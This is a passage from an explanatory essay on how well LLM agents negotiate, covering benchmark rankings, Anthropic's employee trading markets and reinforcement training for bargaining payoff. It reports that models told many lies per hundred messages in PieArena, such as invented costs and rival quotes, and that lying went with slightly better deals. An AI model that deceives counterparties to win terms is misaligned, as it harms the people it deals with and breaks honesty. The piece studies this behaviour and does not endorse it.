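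The losing contracts are a clearer failure, because the prompts told the agents to reject them. GPT-4o-mini produced them in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other older model, in only 2.9%. The first two were the only models in the experiment without built-in reasoning, but they were also the oldest, so either their age or their lack of reasoning could explain the difference.

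Bad arithmetic seems a more likely cause of such contracts than eagerness to agree. In 79% of the cases, the buyer promised to pay more than it could expect to earn. A buyer that forgets demand may fall short will multiply 80 units by $60 and conclude that any payment under $4,800 is profitable, when it loses money above $4,561. The seller has an easier check, because it only needs to multiply the quantity by $30, and sellers made fewer mistakes. A general wish to please would probably have affected both roles.

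### When a strong agent meets a weak one

Liang and Xu conclude that capability creates value but has little to do with how the parties divide it. Capability accounts for 66% of the explained variation in efficiency and only 8% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. However, all the factors together explain only 7% of the variation in efficiency and 15% of the variation in shares. The analysis also uses self-play, so no agent has a weaker opponent to exploit.

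Their mixed pairings are more informative. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

When GPT-5.2 negotiated with GPT-5-mini, it took an average of 58.6% of the surplus across the two roles. As the seller, it held out about 0.4 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did and earned $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini. Pairing different models did not significantly change the total surplus, so the stronger model's extra profit came from its opponent.

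Other experiments had similar results. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that seller agents made up to 14% less profit against stronger buyer agents than against equally capable ones. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where agents traded people's real belongings, stronger Claude models also got better terms.

Across companies, the pattern is much less regular. Liang and Xu had the three flagship models negotiate with each other as both buyer and seller. Averaged over the two roles, Gemini 3 Pro took 57% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 took 49% and Qwen3-Max took 44%. Qwen3-Max took about 60% as a buyer but only 27.3% as a seller.

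In self-play, this weakness seems to have grown as Alibaba's models improved. Sellers kept 47.3% of the surplus with the oldest Qwen model, 33.2% with the mid-tier one and 8.6% with the flagship. Tougher buyers could explain part of the decline, since the same model played both sides. Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that a more capable model is simply a better bargainer.

All nine models also divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, buyers got 40.2% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When the seller was the impatient one, buyers got 70.9%, compared with about 91% in equilibrium. The preference for even splits from earlier experiments therefore persisted in the flagship models, although failing to work out the equilibrium would also push results toward an even split.

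### Thirteen models and a business school

PieArena, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built from business-school exercises, measures surplus creation and surplus share separately. They began with 326 chat models, of which 232 responded reliably. They gave those 232 a case in which no deal was possible because the buyer and seller had incompatible requirements for the use of a site. Only 149 walked away in all six attempts. Further tests and the removal of near-duplicates left 13 models, which took part in over 25,000 negotiations.

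To rank them, Zhu and colleagues estimated a skill θ for each model by fitting

expected share = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂ + s + r))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the skills of the two models, s is the effect of who speaks first, and r is the advantage of the first model's role in that exercise. Unlike a ranking based on wins and losses, this uses how much each side won. It also gives the same result whatever order the matches are played in, which isn't true of ordinary Elo ratings.

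GPT-5 had the highest estimated θ over all exercises, 0.22, and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest, −0.36. If the two meet and neither has an advantage from role or speaking order, GPT-5 should therefore take 64% of the surplus. In price haggling alone, the gap between their θs is 1.01 and GPT-5's expected share is 73%, so it would sell the rice for $1.73.

The ranking covers only completed deals, because failed talks have no surplus to divide, so it overrates some models that fail to reach agreement more often. In multi-issue exercises, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fifth and GPT-4.1 tenth. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly higher average share (0.471 versus 0.462), but it reached agreement only 80.6% of the time, compared with 96.5% for GPT-4.1. Its expected payoff was therefore lower, at 0.380 versus 0.446.

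Models that create a large surplus don't necessarily win a large share. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first for its share in multi-issue deals, but two copies of it reached only 80.0% of the possible total in a job-offer exercise, significantly less than pairs of business students did. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.16. The true correlation may well be higher, because the exercises were different and many of the scores are close together, but a model's score on one measure is still a poor guide to its score on the other.

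Zhu and colleagues also had students negotiate directly with GPT-5. In 68 balanced sessions of a property sale, with roles and speaking order recorded, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. It did significantly better than the students even as a "base agent", without planning tools. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the result could partly reflect an advantage of that role. In a job negotiation where the roles varied, students who had just been coached took 53.8% against GPT-5 with planning tools, though with 40 sessions that lead could easily be due to chance.

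GPT-5 is a commercial assistant that has been through alignment training. Even if that training weakened its negotiating, GPT-5 could still compete with people who had spent a semester studying negotiation.

### What note-taking adds

Before each message, a model using PieArena's planning tools privately updates a summary of the offers so far and of what the other side seems to want, then writes a plan for its next move. The tools don't change the model itself, so any improvement comes without a change in alignment.

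The table shows the share of the possible surplus that pairs of the same model achieved in the job-offer exercise.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 4 | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |

With the tools, six of the 13 models improved significantly, and no model did significantly worse than the students. None of the strongest models improved significantly, partly because they had little left to gain. These results are good evidence that the weaker models had missed available value because they lost track of the negotiation or failed to plan, as the house and car sales also suggested. Taking notes would not have removed a fixed tendency to please.

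The notes helped less with haggling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked twelfth of 13 on price with or without them. Its own bargaining may have changed, since skill estimates are relative and every opponent had the tools too, but planning did not help it catch up with the models ranked above it. In multi-issue cases, Sonnet's rate of correct calculations fell from 80.0% to 56.8% with the tools, perhaps because it had more text to deal with.

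### Lying does not follow rank

A bargainer can win by deceiving the other side, so a high rank might just reflect a willingness to lie. Zhu and colleagues had another language model count lies without showing it which model had written each message. They compared its judgements with those of people and other models.

| Overall rank in PieArena | Lies per 100 messages |
|---|---|
| 1. GPT-5 | 22.6 |
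| 2. Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.2 |
| 3. GPT-5.2 | 33.9 |
| 6. Grok 4 | 11.3 |
| 7. Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 |
| 11. Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 |
| 13. ERNIE 4.5 | 22.6 |

The best and worst negotiators lied equally often, but within a given negotiation, the agent that lied more tended to do somewhat better. In multi-issue deals, an agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent took 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus on average. A difference that large is unusual, and a typical one was associated with about 1.9 points more. This comparison can't show that lying caused the better results, because an agent might lie more when it is already bargaining hard.

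Lying also depended on the situation. Sonnet's rate was 23.3 per 100 messages in multi-issue deals and 50.4 in price haggling, where agents can invent costs and rival quotes that nobody can check. The planning tools lowered the overall rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 26.8 to 19.1 but raised it for GPT-4.1 from 32.9 to 45.7. A single figure for a model's honesty would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing the task and the prompt.

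### Results that don't fit

Yale University announced another large comparison in December 2026. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that it covers five leading models, but the announcement did not name the models or the winner. The description fits the five-model tournament by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues better than PieArena, which also comes from Yale but has 13 models and many more negotiations. Bergemann and Ghili both work at Yale. If their tournament is the source, the analysis is a separate study of price bargaining, not an extension of PieArena.

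Early evidence suggested that greater capability did not lead to better deals. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* found that GPT-4, the most powerful model tested and the best at following instructions, underperformed in the deals it made. Following instructions and bargaining well may have been different skills for models of that generation, or GPT-4's training may have made it too accommodating; the result is consistent with either explanation.

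More recent models still have such problems. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested frontier models on the NegotiationArena games and found persistent biases, as well as patterns in which some models dominated others. The first price also swayed the reasoning model that Cosentino and colleagues tested on the car sale. Better general reasoning evidently does not remove every bargaining error, and an agent can still make many errors while beating weaker opponents.

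### Capability and alignment change together

These rankings can't show how much of a model's success comes from capability and how much from alignment, because companies change both with every release. GPT-5.2 came out after GPT-5 and made no errors in PieArena's calculations. Yet its skill in price haggling was 0.10, against 0.46 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 should take about 59% of the surplus when the two haggle. OpenAI might have changed the preference data, the safety training or the mix of reasoning tasks, and any of these changes could have made the newer model a softer negotiator.

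Liang and Xu argue that RLHF can't explain the differences they found between companies' models, because it should push all models in the same direction. In self-play, Qwen models' deals favoured the buyer, OpenAI models' deals favoured the seller and Google models' deals were close to even. This is a good argument against a single effect common to all RLHF, but each company's training could still have its own effect, since raters at different companies may reward different things. Liang and Xu say that finding the cause would require changing the post-training while keeping the underlying capability fixed.

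Simply adding more models to a ranking would do little to separate the effects of capability and preference training. Suppose researchers scored models on capability and on the amount of preference training, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.95 because newer models have more of both. Their estimate of the effect of preference training would be as uncertain as if they had studied about a tenth as many models with unrelated scores.

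Another difficulty is that the LMArena ratings in the scaling study come from people choosing the answer they prefer, which is almost exactly the judgement that RLHF trains a model to satisfy. The essay *What is LMArena actually measuring* suggests that the ratings may reward persuasiveness rather than intelligence. A persuasive model could well be a good negotiator, so part of the link between rating and payoff might not reflect general capability.

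If pleasing raters usually made models much worse at bargaining, the models in the study that people like best should have won less, but they generally won more. A large, general penalty therefore seems unlikely among these models, though the greater capability of the better-liked models could easily be masking a small one.

### A comparison at equal capability

Comparing models with equal LMArena ratings to control for capability would bias the result against alignment. Suppose a rating is the sum of points for capability and points for a pleasant manner, and that one model has 300 and 100 while another has 200 and 200. Their ratings are equal, but if only capability affects bargaining, the first model will get better deals. A researcher who believes the two are equally capable will wrongly blame the second model's manner.

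A better measure of capability would not depend on human preferences. Quizzes on reservation prices and the value of offers would work, because their questions have right answers and a model's charm would not affect its score. The quizzes should also include harder calculations, such as pricing a bonus that depends on an uncertain event, because accuracy on the calculations in PieArena negotiations ranged from 5.4% to 100% across models.

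The models should also come from one family, in several sizes, with each size trained both with and without a preference stage. Liang and Xu already compared different sizes of Qwen3 and found that larger models made fewer losing contracts, but they did not vary the alignment. A full comparison might give surplus shares like these, which are invented:

| | Demonstrations only | With preference training |
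|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Large model | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Here, preference training costs the small model 4 cents of each dollar of surplus and the large model only 1 cent. Someone who compared only the small model without preference training and the large model with it would find a gain of 11 cents and credit all of it to progress. Testing the other two combinations would show that preference training causes a loss and that greater capability nearly removes it. If the loss instead grew with model size, which Qwen's results as a seller suggest is possible, the effect of training on bargaining would need more attention in better models.

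Preference training can also change capability, so the two versions of each model size may score differently on these quizzes. Researchers could save several checkpoints during training and compare the ones with matching scores. Some scores would match only by chance, so the researchers should retest the chosen checkpoints on new problems before letting them negotiate.

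## Markets where agents trade for real people

Almost all the experiments so far used invented goods, so nobody lost money or property in a bad deal. Anthropic has twice let its Claude models trade things that its employees owned. Both times, the choice of model affected the results more than instructions about how hard to bargain. This matters for alignment because a model's tendency to bargain softly would do more harm if users could not turn it off by asking.

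### One market, run four times

In December 2025, 69 coworkers in San Francisco had Claude agents sell their belongings and buy one another's. Anthropic published the results of this experiment, Project Deal, in April 2026. Each participant had a $100 budget, paid afterwards as a gift card, plus or minus what their agent had earned or spent. Claude first interviewed participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers went into the agent's instructions. The agents then traded in a Slack channel, taking turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Participants could not intervene.

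Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants did not know about this difference. Only the deals from one all-Opus market were carried out. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to hand over the goods.

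Random assignment makes this a better test of the model's effect than a ranking of agents from different companies. The table shows how results changed when a participant had Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the model had no effect.

| | Change with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
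| Price when selling the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

Two more deals is a large difference, since the average participant took part in only 5.4 deals in the market that counted. The price effects are averages, which a few expensive items can pull up, so it is fairer to compare them with the mean price of $20.05 than with the median of $12. Relative to the mean, a seller with Opus earned about 13% more and a buyer with Opus saved about 12%.

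Across the 44 items that each model sold once in the mixed markets, Opus got $3.64 more on average than Haiku. Some individual gaps were much wider. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35. A broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer each time, sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

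The price estimates cover only items that sold, and Anthropic cautions that they may overstate the effect if Opus found better opportunities. But finding a keener buyer is part of what a good agent does for its owner. A raw comparison of prices is less reliable. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but having Haiku as the buyer should account for only $2.45 of that $5.55 gap. The rest could come from differences in the items sold, or from Opus bargaining harder against a weak opponent.

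### Owners who didn't notice

Before Anthropic revealed which market counted, it showed participants their results from all four and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Participants rated their satisfaction with Opus's deals 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale, but chance could easily explain that difference.

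Participants also ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise that they are worse off.

The ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If 61% of all users preferred Opus, as in this sample, a test of this size would detect the preference only about one time in six. The fairness ratings are more precise, but people can call a price fair and still know that another would have suited them better.

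A cost like this could go unnoticed. If our rice seller gets $1.30, the seller sees a gain of 30 cents over the open market but can't tell from the sale that a better agent would have got $1.60. Project Deal's participants could compare four outcomes, which real customers can't, but they had to find differences of a few dollars among bundles of different goods.

These owners had set their own limits, yet they gave both models the same ratings for fairness. This is a problem for any developer who wants to use such ratings to improve negotiating agents. Under the RLHF formula, ratings that ignore price would not change how much a model concedes. But if owners favored courteous replies, and those replies tended to concede more in the training data, the model would learn to concede more even if no one preferred bad deals.

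### Asking for a tougher agent

Participants wanted different things from their agents. One said it was important to seem nice, because the other traders were coworkers. Another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". To measure the effect of such instructions, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which people had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item sold. But they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and after Anthropic adjusted for this, the gain shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Their items were not significantly more or less likely to sell. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

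It's hard to say whether the adjustment for asking prices is right. If aggressive sellers happened to own more valuable things, the adjustment removes a misleading difference. But if they asked for more because they were aggressive, a high asking price is part of the strategy, and the adjustment removes some of the effect Anthropic wanted to measure. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, the first price mentioned strongly predicted the final one.

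The estimate for aggressive buyers is also imprecise. They paid an estimated 56 cents more, but the p-value of 0.778 implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to about $4.50 more. That range includes a saving as large as the $2.45 from using Opus, so the data don't show that the model matters more to buyers than the instructions do. The experiment measured the model's effect more precisely, partly because it compared prices of the same item. For aggressive buyers, it only compared purchases from the same seller, which could be quite different items.

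If the instructions made no difference, the agents' trained character may have overridden them, so that an agent told to lowball its owner's coworkers made reasonable offers anyway. The company that trains the model would then decide how hard every customer's agent bargains, and any bargaining strength lost to alignment would be lost for all of them. Customers who wanted a tougher agent would have to use a different model.

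Alternatively, the agents might have followed their instructions, but their manner didn't affect the price. If so, alignment training that made a model polite wouldn't cost its users money, as long as it didn't also change the prices the model offered.

Anthropic doubts that its agents were bad at following instructions, and its best example is the agent that bought a folding bike in the all-Opus market. Rowan, the person it represented, had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent wiped away tears, talked about its worn-out boots, and announced that it had up to $100 to spend, which a careful buyer would have kept quiet. The seller's agent asked $75, the cowboy offered $55, and they agreed on $65, the same price two agents with no personality would have reached by splitting the difference.

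If agents usually split the difference between opening prices, those prices affect the outcome and tone doesn't, which would fit the results for aggressive sellers. But one bike sale isn't enough to show that agents usually do this. Lowballing also takes money from the other side, whereas talking like a cowboy doesn't, so a model trained to give some weight to other people's interests could adopt the accent and still refuse to bargain hard with a coworker.

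The agents' offers could show which explanation is right. If agents with aggressive instructions opened lower and conceded more slowly than the others, they were following their instructions, and the tactic didn't improve their results. If they opened and conceded like the others, their training had probably overridden the instructions. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra that found people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed, so Project Deal's result may not generalize.

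### Swapping books

Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), controlled the agents' instructions more closely. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor for books their owners would enjoy. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article on the experiment, reports 201 participants. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked.

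According to Colliander's account of Anthropic's report, the ruthless agents did slightly better, by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus brought a gain six times as large, or about 0.12. If the scale ran in equal steps from a person's last choice among ten books to the first, each place would be worth about 0.11. Upgrading the model would then move an owner up about one place, and ruthlessness would do so for roughly one owner in five or six.

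Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, and again found that the model made more difference than the instructions. This is better evidence than the interviews in Project Deal, because the agents' instructions changed while their owners and books stayed the same, so the results can't be explained by aggressive people owning better things.

The instructions did change the agents' behavior. Some of the cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that ranked lower on their owner's list so that every agent could bring one home, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report. These agents had been told to care about the other participants, and giving up a preferred book was a way to do that. Their low scores therefore don't necessarily show weak negotiating, and a low payoff is evidence of an alignment tax only if the principal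 wanted a high one.

These concessions are also evidence against the idea that Claude's character is too fixed for instructions to change, but only for instructions to be generous, which an agreeable model should find easy to follow. The ruthless agents might still have held back, and the gap of 0.02 between the two groups could mean that one became tougher or that the other became softer. The advantage also might not last in a market where every agent was ruthless and none gave way.

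The small effect of ruthlessness could come partly from the kind of market, since a hard bargainer has less room to push for better terms when swapping than when selling. A tough seller can ask for another dollar, but a book can't be divided, and an owner who insists on a better one needs to find somebody who wants the book on offer.

The agents' larger problem was that they knew too little about their owners. Participants ranked ten books themselves, and Anthropic compared these rankings with the agents' guesses. The agents put 61% of the pairs of books in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, but it reports that the market fell short mostly because of this missing information, and less because of how the agents traded. Similarly, in Anthropic's earlier market, an agent bought its owner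 the same model of snowboard that he already had, a mistake that tougher haggling would have made less expensive but not prevented.

Teaching agents to interview their principals better might therefore help more than making the agents tougher, at least in markets where people's tastes differ a lot. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with human ones. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers think AI agents might need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

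### Colleagues with gift cards

All the participants worked for the company that made the agents, and those in Project Deal had volunteered. They would see each other again at work, and the typical item cost no more than lunch. Some preferred losing a few dollars to seeming greedy. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive and that companies might give agents very different incentives. Instructions to bargain hard may have more effect when strangers negotiate a salary, because a tough agent can gain more and its owner has less reason to be kind.

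The agents also all came from one family of models. If Anthropic's training made both Opus and Haiku too ready to concede, comparing the two would not reveal it, and neither would self-play. An agent might even go easier on another Claude model. When one participant's agent said it was buying the 19 ping-pong balls as a gift for itself, the seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". An agent from another company might have been received less warmly as a buyer, or might have asked for more money as a seller.

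Opus and Haiku are also both finished assistants, so neither experiment can separate the effect of capability from that of alignment.

### Norms for agents that negotiate

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how its agents should negotiate. According to two people familiar with the company's thinking, it wanted to learn how lawyers push for their clients while respecting a fair outcome. A summary of the story by 凤凰网 describes work on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with other models whose goals conflict with theirs. Anthropic declined to comment.

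Colliander reports that Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". An agent that trusts everyone could reveal its owner's limit to an opponent that asks cleverly, as some did in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, while one that trusts nobody would turn down good deals. The company has explored having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

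The story relies on unnamed sources and doesn't establish how Anthropic would apply any norms. It suggests that the company sees an agent's firmness as a choice rather than a fixed by-product of making a model helpful. A developer could train a model to press every advantage or to stop once the terms seem fair to both sides, and could call either model aligned.

A signed mandate would leave some of that decision to the user. But if instructions change results as little as they did in the book market, the developer's choice will affect the outcome more than the user's mandate. When an Opus agent sells to a Haiku agent, full loyalty to the seller means taking the extra $2.45 that the buyer's weaker model is likely to give up. A norm of fair outcomes might mean forgoing some of that money, at the expense of the seller, who is paying for the better agent.

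Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, told the *Financial Times* that capable models could give skilled representation to people who could never afford it. But she said the gap in bargaining power could widen if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources. Project Deal's participants rated both models' deals as equally fair, so complaints from people on the losing side may not reveal that gap, and regulators or developers would have to look for it in the prices.

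## Training agents to maximise bargaining payoff

Anthropic's two markets used finished Claude models, so they did not test how well the same models would bargain after being trained to do it. Researchers have trained smaller open models this way, rewarding them for the value of their deals. If a chat model improves sharply under this training, its ordinary training either never taught it to bargain well or left that ability unused. In four studies from 2026, the gains range from undetectable to most of the available surplus.

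### Selfish agents before chat models

Training agents to maximise their bargaining payoff predates chat assistants. Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected conversations in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls that were worth different points to each person. They trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations, then had it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won. The rewarded network got much better terms from the copy, but more of its negotiations with people ended without a deal because it held to its demands until some people gave up.

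*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla et al., 2023) found that agents that practise on a simulated human also fail to learn the value of compromise. The agent that did best with real people was still selfish, but it had also learned to avoid walkaways. It created value for its partners as well as for itself.

Lewis and colleagues started from a network that had been trained only to imitate human bargainers, never as an assistant. Payoff training still improved its results and led it to reach fewer deals, so neither effect on its own is evidence of a problem with alignment.

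### From four negotiations to one update

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose we are training the buyer in the rice example, who can pay up to $2.00, against a seller who needs at least $1.00. The buyer negotiates over the same bag four times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the four negotiations go differently. The reward for each is the buyer's share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal.

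| Outcome | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at $1.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 | +1.46 |
| Buys at $1.60 | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.37 |
| Buys at $1.90 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.73 |
| No deal | 0.00 | −0.30 | −1.10 |

The group mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.274. The last column comes from

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes every token that the buyer wrote in the first two negotiations more likely and every token it wrote in the last two less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The seller's tokens are left out of the update. To limit how far one update can go, the algorithm uses ρ, a token's new probability divided by its old one. It maximises the smaller of ρ × advantage and the same product with ρ confined between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token from the $1.30 purchase by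 more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. The updated buyer then negotiates over new products, and the cycle repeats.

The purchase at $1.90 made the buyer 10 cents, but training still discouraged the behaviour that led to it because the group's average payoff was higher. As the agent improves, that average rises, so a purchase must earn more to be reinforced. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If three purchases cost $1.50 and the fourth $1.49, the one-cent saving gets an advantage of about +1.7.

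If all four negotiations end the same way, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. A buyer that never opens low therefore can't learn that low openings lead to better prices. The single score also covers the whole conversation, so a false claim made before a good deal gets the same credit as the offer that secured it.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, use a variant that compares each negotiation with the average of the others in its group. SocialRL, the Microsoft Research method described in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, instead uses PPO, in which a second network predicts the reward and training favours whatever does better than predicted.

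### Four attempts

The sizes below are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The studies use different scoring scales, so scores can be compared within a study but not between studies.

| Study | Agent | Opponents | Reward | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 buyer, 30B | Trained against a fixed copy of its starting model, also tested on GPT-5.4 | Surplus share, −1 for exceeding the limit or breaking the format | 0.01 → 0.77 |
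| Bergemann and colleagues | Qwen3 buyers and sellers, 8B and 14B | Trained against GPT-4.1, also tested on o3-mini | Surplus share plus up to 1.5 points for format and consistency | Mostly within 2 percentage points of the start |
| *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* | Qwen3, 4B, in six games | Tested against three opponents | Value of the outcome to the principal, from 0 to 1 | 0.39 → 0.62 |
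| Tabacof and Joglekar | Gemma 4 sellers, 2.3B to 31B | Trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, tested on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra | Value of the contract, −0.3 for no deal, with small penalties for bad format and delay | Gains of 0.001 to 0.089 |

Liu and colleagues trained a buyer agent on 802 Amazon products for 60 updates, or about 30,000 negotiations. On 128 new products, training raised the agent's share of the surplus in its deals from 24% to 84% and its agreement rate from 73% to 92%. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, reached agreement about as often as the trained buyer but took only 44% of the surplus.

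The buyer improved unevenly. In the first dozen updates it learned to open far below its limit. It then opened so low that sellers kept walking away, and its reward stalled until about the twentieth update. Next it raised its opening offers a little, and sellers went back to making deals. From the thirtieth update it lowered its offers again, but about 90% of the talks still ended in a deal.

The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain the recovery. In a group with one modest deal worth 0.40 and three failures, the deal has an advantage of +1.73, which is higher than that of the best purchase in our example. Training therefore pushes an agent more strongly toward its occasional compromises when it deadlocks more often.

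One test product was a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer could pay up to $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the buyer offered $50, was refused once, then offered $56 and said this was its maximum. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25, and got the cologne for $30, which it said was the most it could pay.

Liu and colleagues attribute the results of the final phase of training to persuasion, but the offers alone might explain them. In the cologne sale, the seller came down to $30 in its first reply, when the buyer had argued only that its budget was tight. They say that talks grew longer in this phase as the buyer talked sellers down. But their separate figures show that talks where a deal was possible ended up shorter than during the deadlock, while those where no deal was possible stayed long. Sending the same offers with a fixed, neutral message would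 show how much the words add.

SocialRL trained a separate specialist for each of its six games. Two of the games are price negotiations, and in three others the sides trade off several items or terms. In the sixth, Calendar, an agent arranges a meeting at a time that suits its principal.

| Game | Before | After | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace (price) | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.985 |
| Craigslist (price) | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.746 |
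| Calendar (meeting time) | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.702 |
| Job Interview (five terms) | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| Deal-or-No-Deal (three items) | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo (camping supplies) | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.559 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.708 |

GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged between 0.613 and 0.625, so a very small model caught up with three much larger ones, though not with GPT-5.5. The largest gains came in the price games, where the untrained model made elementary mistakes. In Marketplace, its first offer averaged 96% of the most it could pay, and 62% of its opening messages revealed its limit or budget. Training cut the average first offer to 36% of the limit and nearly eliminated the disclosures. Performance improved less in games that require trading one item against another.

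A single model trained on all six games in turn averaged 0.627, but the same training in a deliberately bad order reached only 0.562.

### When training changes little

Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of one model family in the same way, then repeated the training with a higher learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Their sellers negotiated contracts with 7 to 10 terms. A seller scored 0 for its worst possible contract, 1 for its best, and −0.3 if the negotiation failed.

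| Size | Untrained | Standard rate | Tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the standard learning rate, the smallest model showed no detectable gain in payoff. The average value of its contracts rose from 0.469 to 0.496, but its agreement rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9%, and the lost deals offset the improvement. Judging by the training logs, its weights had barely moved. Tripling the learning rate produced a clear gain with fewer updates, so the first result is weak evidence about whether a small model can learn to bargain.

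The standard-rate column shows larger gains for larger models, but with the tripled rate, the 4.5B model gained the most. The two smaller models also have a different architecture from the two larger ones, and the researchers trained each model only once at each rate, so these results don't establish that larger models generally gain more.

Much of the sellers' gains came from their buyers. At the standard rate, the buyers' losses equalled 88% of the sellers' gains for the 12B model and 93% for the 31B model, and the joint total hardly changed. At the tripled rate, the buyers' losses equalled about half of the sellers' gains, and the joint total rose. The strength of the training therefore affected both how much extra value the sellers earned and what share of it came from the buyers.

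### A reward that undid its own lessons

Bergemann and colleagues first trained their models on demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself, then applied GRPO. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B buyer's surplus share rose from 22.4% to 40.8% after the demonstrations, then fell to 20.4% after GRPO. The 14B seller became so selective after the demonstrations that its agreement rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. GRPO raised it to 99.0%.

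They blame the reward, whose surplus component is zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss. Suppose our rice seller, who could get $1.00 elsewhere, meets a buyer who will pay no more than 90 cents. Selling at 90 cents and refusing to sell score the same, so that component gives the seller no incentive to refuse. The 8B seller's results fit this explanation. With o3-mini as the buyer and no profitable price available, the seller agreed to a deal in 4.0% of cases before training, 0.25% after training on the demonstrations and 6.5% after GRPO.

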